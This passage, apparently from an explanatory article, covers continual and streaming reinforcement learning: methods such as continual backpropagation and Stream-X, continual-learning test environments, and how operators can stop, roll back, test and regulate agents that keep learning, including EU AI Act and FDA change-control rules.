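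The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk with PPO, the method used for the Cranfield drone. The robot improved for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million, it failed in every episode, although its body and the floor had not changed. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, and its weights had kept growing.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running score of its usefulness:

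new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

The algorithm periodically resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the unit doesn't disturb the network at first. The unit's score also starts at zero, so the algorithm exempts it from another reset for a while. In one experiment, the last layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, so about one unit was reset every 200 updates.

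A network that learned 100 types of image, five at a time, ended up 5 percent less accurate than one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap. On the walking task, the robot kept improving throughout the experiment when continual backpropagation was combined with a small penalty on large weights. Such a penalty alone also helped, but it made the weights too small for the robot to stick to a good way of walking.

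### Learning without stored data

One unusual step can also disrupt a streaming agent's learning. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024, since revised), Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues made three standard methods learn from one step at a time. Across 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, these methods did little better than acting at random, even with the best of 30 settings for each task.

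Their solution, Stream-X, rescales inputs and rewards to a standard range, keeps activity inside the network in a similar range, and limits the size of every update. For the last of these, it tracks a slowly fading maximum v of recent proposed changes u, separately for each weight:

v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + α u / v

The division keeps each weight from moving by more than α in one step. If the usual change is 0.5 and a freak event produces a change of 50, v jumps to 50 and the weight moves by α instead of a hundred times its usual amount. The weight then learns more slowly than usual until v falls back to 0.5, which takes about 460 steps when β is 0.99.

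With these changes, streaming agents often matched methods that store data. In one simulation, a four-legged robot walked on a floor that switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. Each time a surface returned, the streaming agent did at least as well as it had the last time. SAC, a common method, stored a million past steps, but its performance collapsed after the first switch and didn't recover. A streaming agent also learned to play Pong from pixels on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. It won about 45 percent of its games at first and 97 percent by the end.

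These agents started from scratch, but a real robot would more likely start with a trained policy. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot in the usual way, then let it learn from a stream while they jammed a leg, changed the floor's friction or moved the goals. Streaming learning raised success rates by up to 90 percent. The four best versions beat methods that learn from small batches by 60 percent on average, measured by the highest success rate each reached. A robot can lose that rate later, and on tasks with robot arms, performance did decline over time. The friction test is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives the new coefficient as −1.8 and no real floor has a negative coefficient.

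### Tests with no end

Most of these experiments repeat short tasks. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes a stricter test, a simulated world in which a bigger agent always does better and even the best agent of limited size never finishes learning.

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) presents AgarCL, a continual-learning environment based on the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a cell that grows by absorbing food and smaller cells, and the game never resets. The task changes as the cell grows, because its speed is 100 / mass^0.439. A new cell with a mass of 25 moves at about 24, and one with a mass of 1,000 at about 5, so tactics that worked for the small cell fail for the large one.

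Mohamed and colleagues saved PPO policies after 32 million and 48 million steps and ran them without further learning. In the harder settings, the frozen policies' performance collapsed over time. This is good evidence against freezing policies in such settings, but none of the methods that kept learning played the full game well. These included continual backpropagation and two other methods for preserving plasticity.

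*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler world in which the agent collects mushrooms and sees only the squares around it. One version has two regions, and every 250,000 steps the good mushrooms in one region turn bad and some in the other turn good. PPO got steadily worse with repeated switches, while DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, declined much less. When the researchers froze both agents after 5 million steps, the agents could collect effectively only in the region that had been good at that moment.

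Of six remedies for lost plasticity, only a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values helped both agents consistently. Giving PPO memory through a recurrent network helped more. This version lost no plasticity and performed almost as well as a search program given the location of everything. It still did much worse when its weights were frozen, so memory didn't replace learning in this world. In the hardest version of the world, species die out after the agent has eaten 10,000 of them, and new ones take their place. Every type of PPO stopped improving early there and stayed well below the search programs for the rest of the 10 million steps.

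### Three ways to stop

For an online learner, an operator has to treat halting action, halting updates and restoring an earlier version as separate operations.

| Operation | What continues | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halting action | Learning, unless someone stops it too | The agent learns from standing still |
| Halting weight updates | Actions, with the current weights | The policy falls behind a changing world |
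| Restoring an earlier version | Actions, and perhaps learning | The old policy doesn't suit present conditions |

*Halting action* can corrupt the next update even if learning stops as well. Suppose the cart pauses with the pole leaning 2 degrees, where the estimated value is 80, and a person sets the pole upright, where the value is 90. If the software treats the moments before and after the pause as consecutive steps, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 90 − 80, or 10.1, and the agent credits its last push for what the person did. Stream-X also keeps a fading trace of recent steps and applies part of each correction to them, so those steps would get some of the credit too. It clears the trace at the start of each episode, so the simplest fix is to treat every restart as a new episode.

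*Halting updates* requires freezing the running statistics used to rescale inputs, as well as the weights. Stream-X rescales each input by its running average and spread, which change with every observation. If an operator freezes only the weights, the same sensor reading can still lead to a different action an hour later.

*Restoring an earlier version* removes whatever the agent has learned since, good and bad. Behdin and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. They saved a copy of the learning agent every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without updates. The later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning when the joint was clean, but on the rusting joint the copies had never learned to push hard enough and got worse as the rust built up. Even a well-tested old version may therefore be unfit to take over. The fault that led to the rollback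 may also come back if learning resumes with the same reward in the same conditions.

### Memory from different weights

An agent with a hidden state has another problem, because the state makes sense only together with the weights that produced it. For example, the one-number memory with a multiplier of 0.9 and a steady input of 1 settles at 10, and the rest of the network can recover the input by multiplying by 0.1. If learning raises the multiplier to 0.99, the memory settles at 100, and the network multiplies by 0.01 instead.

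If an operator then restores the old weights but leaves the state at 100, the network calculates the input as 0.1 × 100, or 10, when the input is really 1. As after a pause, the error takes 22 steps to shrink to less than a tenth of its original size. The mismatch is usually small during normal learning because the weights change a little at a time and the state can keep up, but a rollback undoes thousands of updates at once.

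A rollback must therefore restore the weights and a hidden state that fits them. The operator can load the state saved with the old weights, but it will be out of date, like the drone's two-second-old snapshot. It is better to build a new state by running recent inputs through the restored weights. Researchers already do this in training. Wang and colleagues rebuild their agents' memories under the current weights before each round of data collection. Tang and colleagues' recurrent DQN stores old hidden states with its past experience and, because they have gone stale, warms them up before learning from them. A streaming agent keeps no past inputs, so the operator has to record them separately to rebuild the state this way.

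A complete snapshot of a Stream-X agent would also include the traces, the maxima that limit its updates and the averages that rescale its inputs. The traces and maxima each have one number per weight, so they triple the snapshot's size. At four bytes per number, a snapshot of a network with a million weights would take up 12 megabytes, and saving one every minute would produce about 17 gigabytes a day. A complete snapshot of the trillion-weight agent that Oak Lab hopes to build would take up 12 terabytes.

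### Watching a system that changes

An evaluation applies only to the version tested. Dohare and colleagues' walking robot would have passed a test after 3 million steps and failed the same test after 20 million. An agent that updates 50 times a second goes through 180,000 versions an hour. Cursor Tab goes through only 12 to 16 versions a day, but each version handles 25 to 33 million requests.

*Fixed test sets* are the most direct way to follow such changes. Vitchutripop and colleagues found the decline on robot arms by stopping the updates every 10,000 steps and running the current policy through 50 episodes. Fifty episodes give a rough answer. A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time could easily score from 82 to 98 percent, so a drop to 80 percent might go unnoticed in a single round. The test also has to match present conditions, because a robot that has learned to walk with a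 jammed leg may do badly on a test with four working legs. The researchers could include the jammed leg in the test because they had caused the problem themselves.

Lyft tested its system while it was in use by alternating between matching policies and comparing the results. Its team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Alternating works when a bad hour only costs some money, but it would be a poor way to test whether a robot still stops for people, because a failure could injure someone.

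*Drift limits* restrict how far the agent can move from a version that people have tested. Stream-X has a partial limit, since no weight can move by more than α per step. If α is 0.0001, a weight needs at least 10,000 steps to move by 1. This limits behavior only loosely, because small changes to a million weights can add up to a harmful one. A more useful measure would be how often the current version and the tested one choose different actions in the same recorded situations.

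There is some evidence that limiting drift needn't prevent learning. The remedy that helped both agents in Forager limited drift, although it pulled the weights towards random starting values rather than a tested policy. Its purpose was to preserve plasticity, so the result doesn't show whether an operator could use drift as a warning before an agent became dangerous.

*Scheduled snapshots* let investigators find out when a behavior first appeared by testing versions saved before and after an incident. With 1,000 snapshots, about ten tests are enough to narrow this down to the interval between two consecutive snapshots, provided the behavior persisted once learned. Snapshots can also replace a faulty policy, but saved policies failed in both the rusting pendulum and AgarCL when conditions changed, so an operator should test old snapshots regularly before relying on them. Behdin and colleagues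 recommend keeping a fallback policy as well. A simple policy that people designed for stopping safely may stay usable longer than a week-old snapshot of the learner, though it also has to work with worn joints.

Reading the internal numbers is harder still. In the 512-unit layer described above, continual backpropagation makes 512 resets in about 100,000 updates. Some units survive and others are replaced several times, but a probe trained on that layer would gradually be reading different units from those it was trained on. Someone would have to retrain and retest the probe on a schedule, and if it raised no alarm, that might only be because it was out of date. It would also be harder to know what to train a probe to find in an agent like OaK, which invents its own features and subtasks.

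### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators usually approve a product as it is on a particular day, which doesn't suit a product that keeps changing. The EU's AI Act addresses this in two places, and separately requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a company ranks job applicants with software that learns from how well the company's hires perform. If the software wrongly gives low ranks to applicants from one school, the company hires none of them, and the software never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The rule is about bias in the data, so it wouldn't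 by itself cover a robot that gradually loses its ability to walk.

The other provision, in Article 43, requires a high-risk system that changes substantially to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

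The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices, under a law from December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The agency's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

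- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes affect one another

For example, a company might plan to retrain its software for detecting irregular heartbeats whenever it has collected recordings from enough new patients. The protocol could require the new version to detect at least 95 percent of cases in a separate test set without raising more false alarms than the old one. If the new version fails, the company keeps using the old one. Plans can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but the changes have to be specific enough for the company to verify.

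This works well for a system that changes in distinct versions, like Cursor Tab. A streaming agent produces a new version at every step, and at 50 steps a second there is no time to run a clinical test set on each one. Its maker would have to get approval for a range of permitted behavior and show that the agent can't leave it, which the drift limits tested so far don't guarantee. A more realistic design would have one copy learn in the background while a frozen copy does the work, and replace the frozen copy only after the new one passes its tests. The device would adapt more slowly than Sutton wants, but the version in use would always have been tested.
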